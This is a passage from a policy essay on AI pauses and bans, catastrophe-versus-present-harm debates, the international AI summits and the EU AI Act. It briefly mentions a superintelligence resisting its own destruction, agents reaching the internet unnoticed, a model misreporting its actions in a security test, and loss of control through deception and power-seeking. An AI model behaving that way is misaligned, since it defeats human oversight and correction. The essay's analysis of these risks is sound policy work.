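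The pause has a simpler test, the amount of computing used in training. Its limit of 10²⁵ operations is about 32 times what GPT-3 needed and roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so it would cover some models that the 2023 letter did not. Software that reads mammograms or balances an electricity grid needs far less computing and would stay legal.

### Floridi's objection

In September Floridi told Fontevecchia that people should not try to brake AI but should add it to their lives "intelligently and critically". His reasoning goes back to the AI4People committee's idea that AI can be underused, which in medicine can lead to deaths. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients whom an unused system would have saved.

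Floridi supports regulating AI. In November 2023, eight months after the pause letter, Floridi and Baracchi (2023) wrote to the leaders of France, Germany and Italy, urging EU institutions and governments to find a compromise that preserved the "integrity and ambition" of the AI Act. His other writing that year implies that a pause would have protected people from minds that did not exist. The letter's signatories feared "ever more powerful digital minds", but Floridi held that language models neither reason nor understand.

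By the same reasoning, however, Floridi has little cause to oppose a ban that covers only superintelligence. If no such system is coming, the ban forbids nothing that anyone could build and deprives no patient of treatment. His objection applies only to measures that also stop ordinary AI, as the bill's pause and its list of traits would. He could answer that banning an imaginary machine makes people more afraid of real ones. That may be true, but he would need evidence about public opinion to support it.

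### Lives lost to delay

Suppose that a pause costs *c* lives a year for *T* years, because people die whom AI would have saved. Suppose also that it lowers the chance of extinction by *d*, and that extinction would kill *N* people. The pause saves more lives than it costs, on average, if

*d* × *N* > *c* × *T*, or *d* > *cT*/*N*.

The figures here are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose a five-year pause leads to 1 million deaths a year that AI would have prevented, and extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. The expected number of lives saved equals the number lost if the pause cuts the chance of extinction by 5 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.06 percentage points. At 10 million deaths a year, it has to cut the chance by about 0.6 points. Roughly 10 million people die of cancer each year, so the higher figure amounts to assuming that AI would have ended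 cancer deaths on the day the pause began.

An even more generous assumption is that AI would have prevented every death. About 62 million people die each year, so a five-year delay would result in 310 million deaths and would break even at 3.8 percentage points.

The calculation depends on how much of the extinction risk a pause would remove, though people often argue about how likely extinction is. Someone could think AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still oppose a pause if they expected it not to reduce that risk. The next table shows the share of the risk that a five-year pause would have to remove to break even.

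| Chance of extinction without a pause | Delay costs 1 million lives a year | Delay costs 10 million a year | Delay costs 62 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% of the risk | 6% | 38% |
| 1% | 6% | 61% | Cannot break even |
| 0.1% | 61% | Cannot break even | Cannot break even |

Ege Erdil estimates about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. If an explosion had a 1 in 20 chance of killing everyone, the risk from this source would be 1%. A pause that caused 1 million deaths a year would be worthwhile if it removed about a sixteenth of that risk, which seems modest. If it caused 10 million deaths a year, it would have to remove well over half.

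A pause on frontier AI alone would forfeit only part of AI's benefits, because people could keep using existing models and narrow tools. If only a tenth of the 10 million lives depended on new frontier models, the pause would forfeit 1 million lives a year, and the break-even point would fall from 0.6 to 0.06 points. The true share may be larger, and it may be growing. Frontier models that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might also speed up medical research. A law that took away existing models, as the bill's list of traits might, would lose more of AI's benefits.

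The calculation leaves out the benefits to people whom AI would have made healthier or richer without saving their lives, which matter to Floridi. It also leaves out the risk of catastrophes that would kill millions of people but not everyone.

### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who would have lived later. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a loss, since those people would never exist to suffer it. If it is a loss, the break-even point falls sharply. This table assumes a five-year delay and 100 million births a year for as long as humanity lasts.

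| Whose lives count | Cut in extinction risk needed at 1 million deaths a year | At 10 million deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 160 |
| Also those born over the next 1,000 years | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Over the next 10,000 years | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Over the next million years | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 2 million |

The lower rows apply only if nothing else ends humanity first. If other dangers, such as nuclear war, carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, humanity could expect to survive about 1,000 more years, and the second row would apply.

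Bostrom took this reasoning much further in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He began by arguing for speed, calculating that if people could one day settle the galaxies around our own, at least 10¹⁴ potential lives would be lost for each second of delay. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the potential lives that extinction would. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

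His 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, which concludes that people should accept a risk of up to 97%, looks like a complete reversal, but much of the difference comes from leaving out future generations. The 97% also comes from comparing superintelligence now with never having it, whereas the only people lost to a five-year pause would be those who die during it. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, the pause would break even if it lowered the risk by 3.8 percentage points.

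Bostrom's argument is therefore a strong one against a permanent ban, such as the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, but much weaker against a pause that makes superintelligence safer. For anyone who gives future generations substantial weight, it is weak against both, provided the ban or pause reduces the risk.

### Refusing to give a number

Floridi would probably decline to estimate any of these figures. He classes superintelligence with Russell's teapot, and an invented number would not change that. Risk-first writers reply that refusing to give a probability amounts to assuming it is zero. A government that rejects a pause because of the lives that would be lost is acting as if the pause would reduce the risk by less than the break-even amount, even if no minister has a figure in mind.

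This reply works well against an objection based on lives lost to underuse, because Floridi can't consistently count the patients a delay would kill while refusing to estimate how many people it might save. But the reply doesn't show that the estimate should be above zero. People sensibly act as though the chance of an alien invasion next year were zero. Whether superintelligence can be dismissed in the same way is a factual question, and after the results of 2026 it is hard to say that it can.

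Floridi's argument is stronger when the probabilities are very small. Bostrom himself described the difficulty in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him with a vast number of extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can increase the promise until the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet's contents. A person who always decides by multiplying probabilities by stakes would then have to hand over the wallet.

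Governments are in a similar position in the bottom row of the table, where a one-in-20-million reduction in risk would justify 5 million deaths. Nobody can estimate the effects of a pause that precisely. A pause might even raise the risk of extinction slightly, for example if AI would have helped to stop an engineered pandemic. When the break-even point is so low, a government can't use the calculation to decide whether to pause, because nobody knows whether a pause would raise or lower the risk overall.

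Ignoring tiny probabilities has problems of its own. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every rule for ranking risky options has at least one of three unwelcome features. Under some rules, we would give up a sure benefit, however large, for a minute chance of an enormous one. Under others, we would pass up enormous gains to avoid a minute increase in risk. The rest rank options inconsistently, so that A beats B and B beats C, but A doesn't beat C.

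The case for a pause doesn't depend on solving this paradox. If only people now alive count, the break-even reductions in risk are 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 160. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road crash is about 1 in 100, and people don't regard support for seat-belt laws as a case of Pascal's mugging. Whether a pause could reduce the risk by that much depends largely on whether governments could make it work.

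### Enforcing a pause

Very large training runs need very large data centres, which are hard to hide. But a fixed limit on computing would become outdated. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train would take about 3 × 10²³ after five years, as much as GPT-3 did in 2020. The department would have to keep lowering its limit, and each lower limit would cover more ordinary work.

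Chips could also accumulate during a pause. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year, developers would have 32 times as much after five years, and their models might improve very suddenly when the pause ended. Another of Sanders's bills, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, would help by banning the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Inspectors can check a building site more easily than a training run. But data centres also serve hospitals and banks, so the moratorium would be much less targeted than a limit on training.

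The department's powers would also be most useful before anyone built a superintelligence. Sanders and Casar want the department to supervise the destruction of any such system, but a system able to disempower humanity might be able to prevent its own destruction.

### Getting other countries to stop

President Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. But Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, according to Sanders's office.

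A simple model shows why it matters who is right. Two countries can each pause or race. If both pause, each gets 3 units of benefit. If both race, each gets 1. A country that pauses alone gets 0. If a country that races alone gets 2, because it risks losing control of what it builds, each country does better to pause when it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to pause. Reliable inspections could then be enough to secure an agreement.

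If racing alone brings 4 units, because the winner dominates the world, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. The climate model of ten countries has the same problem, and inspections won't solve it without penalties for cheating. Hassabis's and Amodei's remarks fit a payoff of 2, and Trump's fits a payoff of 4. The difference depends largely on misalignment, because a superintelligence is worth little to makers who can't control it. A government that regards AI as a tool its owners can always control therefore has more reason to race, which is awkward for Floridi, who favours neither a race nor a pause.

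The bill would direct the United States to seek an international ban, but the American pause would start without one. Casar acknowledges that people in the technology industry and elsewhere object to this, and their objection is serious. Suppose an American pause cut the risk from American models by 1 percentage point but added 0.5 points by encouraging foreign developers to hurry. The net cut would be 0.5 points, not quite enough to justify a delay that caused 10 million deaths a year. An agreement with China would improve the result on both counts. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has called for one that covers "basic inspections and safety standards".

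### Who gains from a pause

A pause also redistributes power. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* (2023), Spinellis objected that the open letter mainly targeted OpenAI and would give its competitors, including companies that employed some of the signatories, time to catch up. The Sanders and Casar bill might favor the largest companies, which are best able to do the work of winning a charter. It would also give officials a great deal of power, since they would decide who could build the most capable systems.

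Floridi told Italpress that people should worry about who controls what, and that worry could apply to such a department. But a race also concentrates power, perhaps more permanently. Courts and voters can overrule a government department, but they might not be able to overrule a company or a president with sole control of an obedient superintelligence. A ban would therefore have to bind military laboratories as well as private ones, or it could leave the state with the monopoly it was meant to prevent.

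## The AI summits and the charge that catastrophe talk distracts

Legislators now debate pauses and bans because governments have spent several years discussing whether AI could kill everyone. Floridi thinks that discussion does harm even when it leads to no law, because people who worry about superintelligence give less attention to existing problems.

### A "rich-world preoccupation"

In 2022 Floridi wrote that he used to find belief in superintelligence merely funny, but had come to think it "irresponsibly distracting". He called it "a rich-world preoccupation", likely to worry people in wealthy societies who forget what oppresses everyone else. He contrasted it with 2019 figures from UNICEF and the World Health Organization, which showed that about 2.2 billion people lacked safely managed drinking water, 4.2 billion lacked safely managed sanitation, and 3 billion had no basic handwashing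 facilities. Elon Musk had guessed that AI was probably our biggest existential threat, and Floridi replied that the biggest threat is climate change.

In November 2026 Floridi listed worries for Italpress about control, data and the environment. These concern harms of AI itself, which dirty water is not. He has therefore argued both that talk of catastrophe distracts from poverty and climate change and that it distracts from the harm AI does today. Evidence for one claim need not support the other, and nearly all the research concerns AI's present harms.

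Floridi objects to warnings like the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. Leading AI scientists and company heads signed it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) quotes the statement, which asks the world to treat the danger of AI wiping out humanity as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories weren't asking for a higher priority than that, though they didn't mention climate change or poverty. The journal *Nature* soon replied with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a philosopher's answer to that editorial, asks why people shouldn't care about both.

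Like Floridi, *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* connects worry about AI catastrophe with wealth. It criticises rich countries for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and argues that their framing of existential risk draws investment into the digital economy at the expense of formerly colonised countries. But it also says people shouldn't play down existential risks entirely, and that the usual list of immediate harms serves the global South badly too.

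The charge that catastrophe talk distracts is a fair criticism of who sets the agenda, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. An AI that killed everyone would also kill the people without clean water, who had the least say in building it.

The charge that catastrophe talk distracts is weak as a complaint about money. In 2023 Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. That was a large sum for the field, but divided among 2.2 billion people it comes to less than 5 pence each. Ministers' time and newspapers' front pages are scarcer than money on that scale, so the charge has to be mainly about attention.

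### Does talk of extinction cause the distraction?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the version about AI's present harms as a formal argument. Its opening premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate discussions of policy while asking to regulate themselves.
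- Companies turn public debate towards the future.
- Politicians draft laws for systems that don't exist yet.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so anyone making the argument needs to show that they are.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that anyone has shown that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. The release of ChatGPT explains both the spread of extinction talk in 2023 and the near-octupling of funding for generative AI that year, to $25.2 billion, because it frightened people and attracted investors. Even if the warnings had brought in money, some of it could have paid for work on present harms. The executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk did so alongside academics, politicians and members of civil society groups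 who had no product to sell. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer. The reasoning is still good, but it shows only that the causal claim lacks evidence, not that it is false.

Other critics question the motives behind the warnings. Diéguez (2026), in *Contener a Silicon Valley y otros empeños difíciles*, argues that the elite who control AI stir up fear of an apocalypse so that governments will let them act without regulation. SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative* (2026) announces a press briefing on whether financial interests lie behind the calls to slow down. Villarreal (2026) covered the briefing under the headline *Distracción, 'marketing' y cero responsabilidades* ("distraction, marketing and zero responsibility"). The suspicion persisted in September, even after that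 summer's real break-ins by AI agents.

Companies can also gain from dismissing warnings of catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues report that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said current problems deserve our full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions about what AI will do. A company that trains very large models has a strong reason to prefer that politicians focus on something other than limiting them. If executives profit from both the warnings and their dismissal, we can't use those profits to judge which is the distraction.

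### An experiment with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

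One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

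The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm. Ratings of present harms matter more for the distraction hypothesis. The table shows how much the headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. A negative number would be a sign of distraction.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Change | *P* value | *P* after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
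| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by luck.

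Only one of the seven changes is negative. It deserves some attention because it narrowly misses significance even after correction. But the larger third study, designed partly to check such results, didn't find the drop again. Based on its *P* value, the true change in that study was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 looks unlikely.

In the first study, reading about extinction made people think AI *more* capable of causing present harm, the opposite of what the distraction charge predicts. This was the only result that survived correction. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) had predicted something similar, arguing that discovering one danger draws attention to others like it. The effect weakened in the third study, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

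Whatever they had read, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. All the participants lived in rich countries, so if superintelligence is a rich-world preoccupation, only a minority of people there share it.

### What ratings leave out

Participants in the experiment could rate both extinction and biased hiring software 9 out of 10, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends more time on one has less for the other. Reading five headlines in one sitting may also affect people differently from years of coverage. The participants were members of the public, not ministers, editors or research funders.

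*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It counts the experiment as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas leave documented harms less visible. Since surveys cannot test that claim, someone would have to compare budgets, bills and grants from before and after extinction became a prominent topic, and find a way to separate its effect from everything else that changed.

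Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants how important they considered other societal issues, which is closer to Floridi's complaint about water. But their test of the distraction hypothesis covers only harms caused by AI.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The international AI summits offer a rougher test, at the level of governments, of the charge that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Over a little more than two years, the hosts reduced catastrophe from a main topic on the agenda to a minor one. If the charge were right, present harms should then have received more serious treatment.

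| Summit | Main subject | Principal results |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks from frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration and backed an international scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks |
| Paris, February 2025 | Public interest, sustainability and work | About 60 countries and international bodies signed a statement, without the US or the UK |
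| New Delhi, February 2026 | Impact and development | Nearly 90 countries and international bodies, including the US and the UK, endorsed a declaration |

China and the United States both signed a declaration at Bletchley warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It also listed fairness, bias and privacy as matters that governments had to address, and expressed hope that AI would help with the Sustainable Development Goals. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, argued in a speech in London on the opening day that a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm faces a threat that is existential for him. Two days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that covered both discrimination and reports on the largest models. The American government was therefore working on both agendas in the week when catastrophe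 had the most publicity.

Early in 2024, according to the paper on the Global Digital Compact, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems. Its list of near-term risks included cyber-attacks, terrorist content and child sexual exploitation material. The committee added that nobody could rule out a catastrophe, and noted the lack of early-warning indicators.

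In Seoul the organisers added innovation and inclusion to the programme, but the most specific result was about extreme risk. Sixteen companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia promised to define the level of severe risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The promises were voluntary, and each company would choose its own limits.

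### What Paris and New Delhi promised

The Paris summit came closest to the approach Floridi argues for. The signatories of its statement committed to narrowing digital divides, avoiding concentration in the AI market, protecting workers, and making AI sustainable for "people and the planet". They launched an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. A new foundation called Current AI, which supports AI in the public interest, started with $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

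On safety, the signatories praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the companies' promises, but added little. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted more urgency about security risks and how soon very powerful systems might arrive. The British government gave a related reason for refusing to sign, saying the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The American objection was quite different. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", and warned against excessive regulation.

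The biggest sum announced in Paris was for neither agenda. President Macron presented €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI, much of it for data centres. That is roughly 280 times the initial budget of Current AI, or about €50 for each of the 2.2 billion people in Floridi's figures. Private investors would probably not have spent the money on wells otherwise. Still, if something overshadowed the public interest in Paris, it was more likely the commercial race than talk of extinction, which was barely on the programme.

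The New Delhi summit continued in this direction. Its declaration included a charter for wider access to the basic resources of AI and a "Global AI Impact Commons", where countries can share and copy successful uses. The Commons resembles the Oxford database of AI for social good but has the advantage of government backing. There was also a shared collection of tools and tests for trustworthy AI. All these measures were voluntary. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, counted more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment pledges. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, pledged most of that money, to be invested over periods of up to a decade.

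In Seoul, companies had agreed to name risks that would make them stop. Risk-first critics think this kind of commitment was missing in New Delhi, where leading developers separately agreed to share anonymised data on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. Both New Delhi promises are useful, particularly to countries whose languages the developers had neglected, but neither would stop a dangerous model. Stuart Russell was glad there were any commitments at all, and said governments should turn them into binding law.

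### Did present harms gain?

Concerns about AI's present harms gained prominence at the summits, and a little more funding. The $400 million for Current AI is more than Britain first gave its safety taskforce. But no summit produced a binding rule on bias, data or emissions, even after catastrophe was no longer the main topic. Development and investment mostly took its place.

Britain is a harder case for the view that concern about catastrophe and concern about present harms can coexist. Days after the Paris summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government therefore dropped one present harm, bias, to concentrate on more extreme ones. But fraud and child abuse are also present harms,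 and ministers were by then talking less about extinction than they had at Bletchley. Their motive seems to have been security, and perhaps a wish to stay close to Washington.

Four summits with different hosts can't establish much about cause. The change of American president between the Seoul and Paris summits probably mattered more than any argument about distraction. But the series does count against the idea that attention taken from catastrophe will automatically shift to water, bias or the climate.

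### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report that governments backed at Bletchley has outlasted the summit's agenda. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who signed the 2023 pause letter, and more than 100 experts contribute to it. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared shortly before the New Delhi summit.

The 2026 edition classifies present and extreme risks together. Its malicious use category covers fraud and fake sexual images as well as cyber-attacks and biological weapons. Malfunctions include both everyday unreliability and loss of control. Systemic risks are the effects on jobs and on human autonomy, including people's reliance on AI companions. This arrangement makes sense because the harms often share a cause. Users can't easily see when a model invents a legal citation or when it misreports what it did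 during a security test.

The report also gives Floridi some support. The January 2025 edition had separate chapters on market concentration, privacy and the environment, which correspond closely to the worries he listed in November 2026. The 2026 edition has no such chapters because it narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do. The aim of going deeper where the evidence is newest was reasonable, and other bodies study the rest, as the IEA does for energy. But governments read this report before summits, so a subject it drops is less likely to get their attention. This is probably the best evidence of institutional distraction in the summit series, though it falls well short of proving that a law or budget changed.

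### Where the agendas share machinery

Several writers deny that there are two separate agendas. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI well short of human level can already make other existential risks worse, and could also help people deal with them. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects to defining the field by catastrophe and argues that no sharp boundary separates catastrophic risks from other risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* recommends a "joined-up approach", partly because specialists who work separately may waste effort.

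Incident reporting is the clearest example of a shared measure. A sepsis model was already in use in hospitals when outsiders found that it performed badly, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice that its agents had reached the internet. A duty to monitor and report would have helped in both cases, and one public register could record both. For extreme risks, the register would have to include near misses, because it would be too late to learn from an actual extinction.

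Outside audits also serve both purposes, but less completely. Auditors of either kind need legal access to a company's systems and records, and protection from being fired for reporting bad news. But checking a hiring system for bias means comparing its decisions across groups of applicants, while testing whether a frontier model could help someone build bioweapons requires biologists and secure facilities. Some other measures serve only one purpose, such as a limit on training compute, which doesn't help a rejected applicant, or a right to appeal automated decisions, which doesn't help contain an escaped agent.

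Whether the agendas compete therefore depends on how much of the cost they share. Suppose an inspectorate's legal powers, secure access and basic staff cost 60 units, and a programme on either present harms or extreme risks costs another 20. Two separate inspectorates would cost 160 units, while one that ran both programmes would cost 100. A government that had already spent 80 on an inspectorate with one programme could add the other for 20. If it refused to spend more than 80, it would have to choose between them, and Floridi's complaint would be correct about that government, as it may have been about Britain's decision on bias. Spending the other 20 units would remove the conflict without requiring anyone to stop talking about extinction.

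## European and Californian law on AI risk

The European Union and California have both passed AI laws, whereas the AI summits produced only voluntary promises. The EU's AI Act mainly regulates what people use AI for, and it grew partly out of guidelines Floridi helped write. California's SB 53 deals with catastrophes that the most capable models might cause.

### From AI4People to the AI Act

According to AI4People, its framework was adopted by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2019 and "underpins the regulatory process that led to the AI Act".

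The first claim is largely true. The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 with 52 members, including Floridi. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published that December, lists all five AI4People principles by name and credits the project with proposing and justifying them. The group also drew on other sources. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019), who coordinated the work, describes a statement by the European Group on Ethics as the first theoretical input to it.

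The final guidelines of April 2019 have four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group dropped beneficence, which Smuha lists among the most controversial points in the drafting. Some of its content survives in one of the seven requirements that follow from the principles. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises this requirement as AI systems should benefit all human beings, including future generations. The requirement applies to the systems people build, so a hospital that neither builds nor buys AI can't violate it. Floridi's complaint about underuse rests on beneficence, so dropping that principle removed the main support for his complaint from the guidelines.

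The evidence for AI4People's second claim is more mixed. The Act's preamble cites the 2019 guidelines and repeats their seven requirements, while noting that they are not binding. The expert group's second report, on policy and investment, is probably closer to the Act. Smuha recounts that the group used it to ask the Commission to consider compulsory record-keeping, audits and advance oversight for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. The Act now requires much the same of "high-risk" systems.

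However, the Commission didn't simply turn its experts' advice into law. In 2020 two of the group's ethicists complained that the Commission had failed to listen to them, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. EU governments and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models after the Commission's 2021 proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide its research service updated in October 2026. Floridi's remark to ISSNAF that the guidelines became the Act's "ethical frame" is defensible, but "underpins" is too strong for a law of 113 articles that borrows many of its mechanisms from EU rules on product safety.

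### Longer-term concerns and red lines

The 2018 draft had a section on "critical concerns", which covered identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, scoring citizens, autonomous weapons, and "potential longer-term concerns". The part on longer-term concerns reads much like risk-first writing. In it, the group wrote that some scenarios might be very unlikely but extremely harmful, and recommended spending money to reduce uncertainty about them. In a footnote, the group warned that an AI which repeatedly redesigned itself might lose its alignment with human values, "even if its designers carefully implemented them". The group acknowledged in the draft that its members disagreed about the section, and respondents to the public consultation, which drew more than 500 comments, were just as divided.

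The final text keeps a short paragraph on the need to assess such concerns regularly. The examples moved to a footnote, according to which some members took superintelligence and artificial consciousness seriously as long-term risks but "many others consider this unrealistic". In *No red lines*, an article based on interviews with members, Klöver and Fanta wrongly say that the section disappeared completely. They also report that Floridi and another ethicist, Virginia Dignum, had threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in.

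That report is hard to reconcile with Floridi's recollection that the group spent its time on bias, accountability and data governance. Smuha remembers that members discussed artificial general intelligence and artificial moral agents more than anything else, and debated them until the last hour of their last meeting. If Klöver and Fanta are right, Floridi was partly responsible for the length of that debate.

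Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz and a member of the group, was the best-known critic of its guidelines. He and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to define "red lines", or things nobody in Europe should do with AI. They proposed several, including citizen scoring, automated facial recognition and research on autonomous weapons. Metzinger says industry representatives then pushed to have the term removed. Metzinger (2019) told the European Parliament in his slides that March, "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more." After publication he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He accused industry of cultivating ethical debate to delay regulation, but he also thought the guidelines were the best in the world. Häggström (2019),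 who had helped Metzinger draft passages that the group left out, shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

Metzinger's charge against industry is plausible on the red lines. By Klöver and Fanta's count, 26 of the 52 members came from companies or their lobbying associations, and four were experts in ethics. The charge explains less about the long-term risks, since Smuha says that the split over general AI often didn't divide industry from everyone else, and the two members who reportedly threatened to leave were academics. Metzinger also overstates the loss, because the final guidelines treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute and say that a system should not go ahead if it can't respect them. Still, a ban on scoring citizens is clearer than a requirement to respect dignity, because people can argue endlessly about whether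 a system violates dignity.

By December 2026 much of what the group had softened was binding law:

| Concern in the 2018 draft | Position under EU law in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Identification without consent | The Act bans building face databases by indiscriminate scraping, and bans police from live biometric identification in public, with exceptions |
| AI that passes for human | Developers must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious |
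| Citizen scoring | The Act bans social scoring |
| Autonomous weapons | The Act exempts military uses |
| Self-improving general AI | The Act has no ban, but developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks |

Metzinger feared that a debate about ethics would replace law. In this case it at most delayed the law, which turned out stricter than the guidelines.

### How the Act grades uses

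The Act sorts uses of AI by the danger they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act*, its official guide, describes four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act prohibits nine practices, among them social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The ninth, which took effect on 2 December 2026, is AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.
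- **High risk.** Examples are software that sorts job applications, marks exams, scores borrowers or controls safety in robot-assisted surgery. Developers have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible.
- **Limited risk.** People must know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at certain AI-generated content.
- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters and most other systems face no new duties.

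The Commission calls this approach "risk-based", which is easy to confuse with "risk-first". A risk-based law sets stricter rules for riskier activities, and it need not deal with catastrophe at all. A risk-first approach puts preventing the worst outcomes ahead of everything else.

The EU AI Act grades uses of AI by risk. A program that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk even at a firm that hires ten people a year, while a chatbot with 100 million users doesn't unless it is designed for one of the listed purposes. This makes sense if the aim is to protect people from unfair decisions they can't see or challenge. It would be poorly suited to identifying catastrophic risks, because it starts from what a system is for, and the same general-purpose model can rank applicants, write poems or break into a network.

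### General-purpose models with "systemic risk"

The chapter that governments and the Parliament added covers models instead of uses. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". This is a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities, could seriously affect public health, safety, rights or society as a whole, and can spread widely as other companies build on the model. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify smaller models as posing systemic risk.

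Developers of these models have to test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The law leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It names four risks that every signatory has to examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
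- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model

The Code lists misalignment, deception and power-seeking among the possible sources of loss of control. The expert group had reduced this concern to a paragraph and a footnote in 2019, but six years later it appeared in a document that regulators use.

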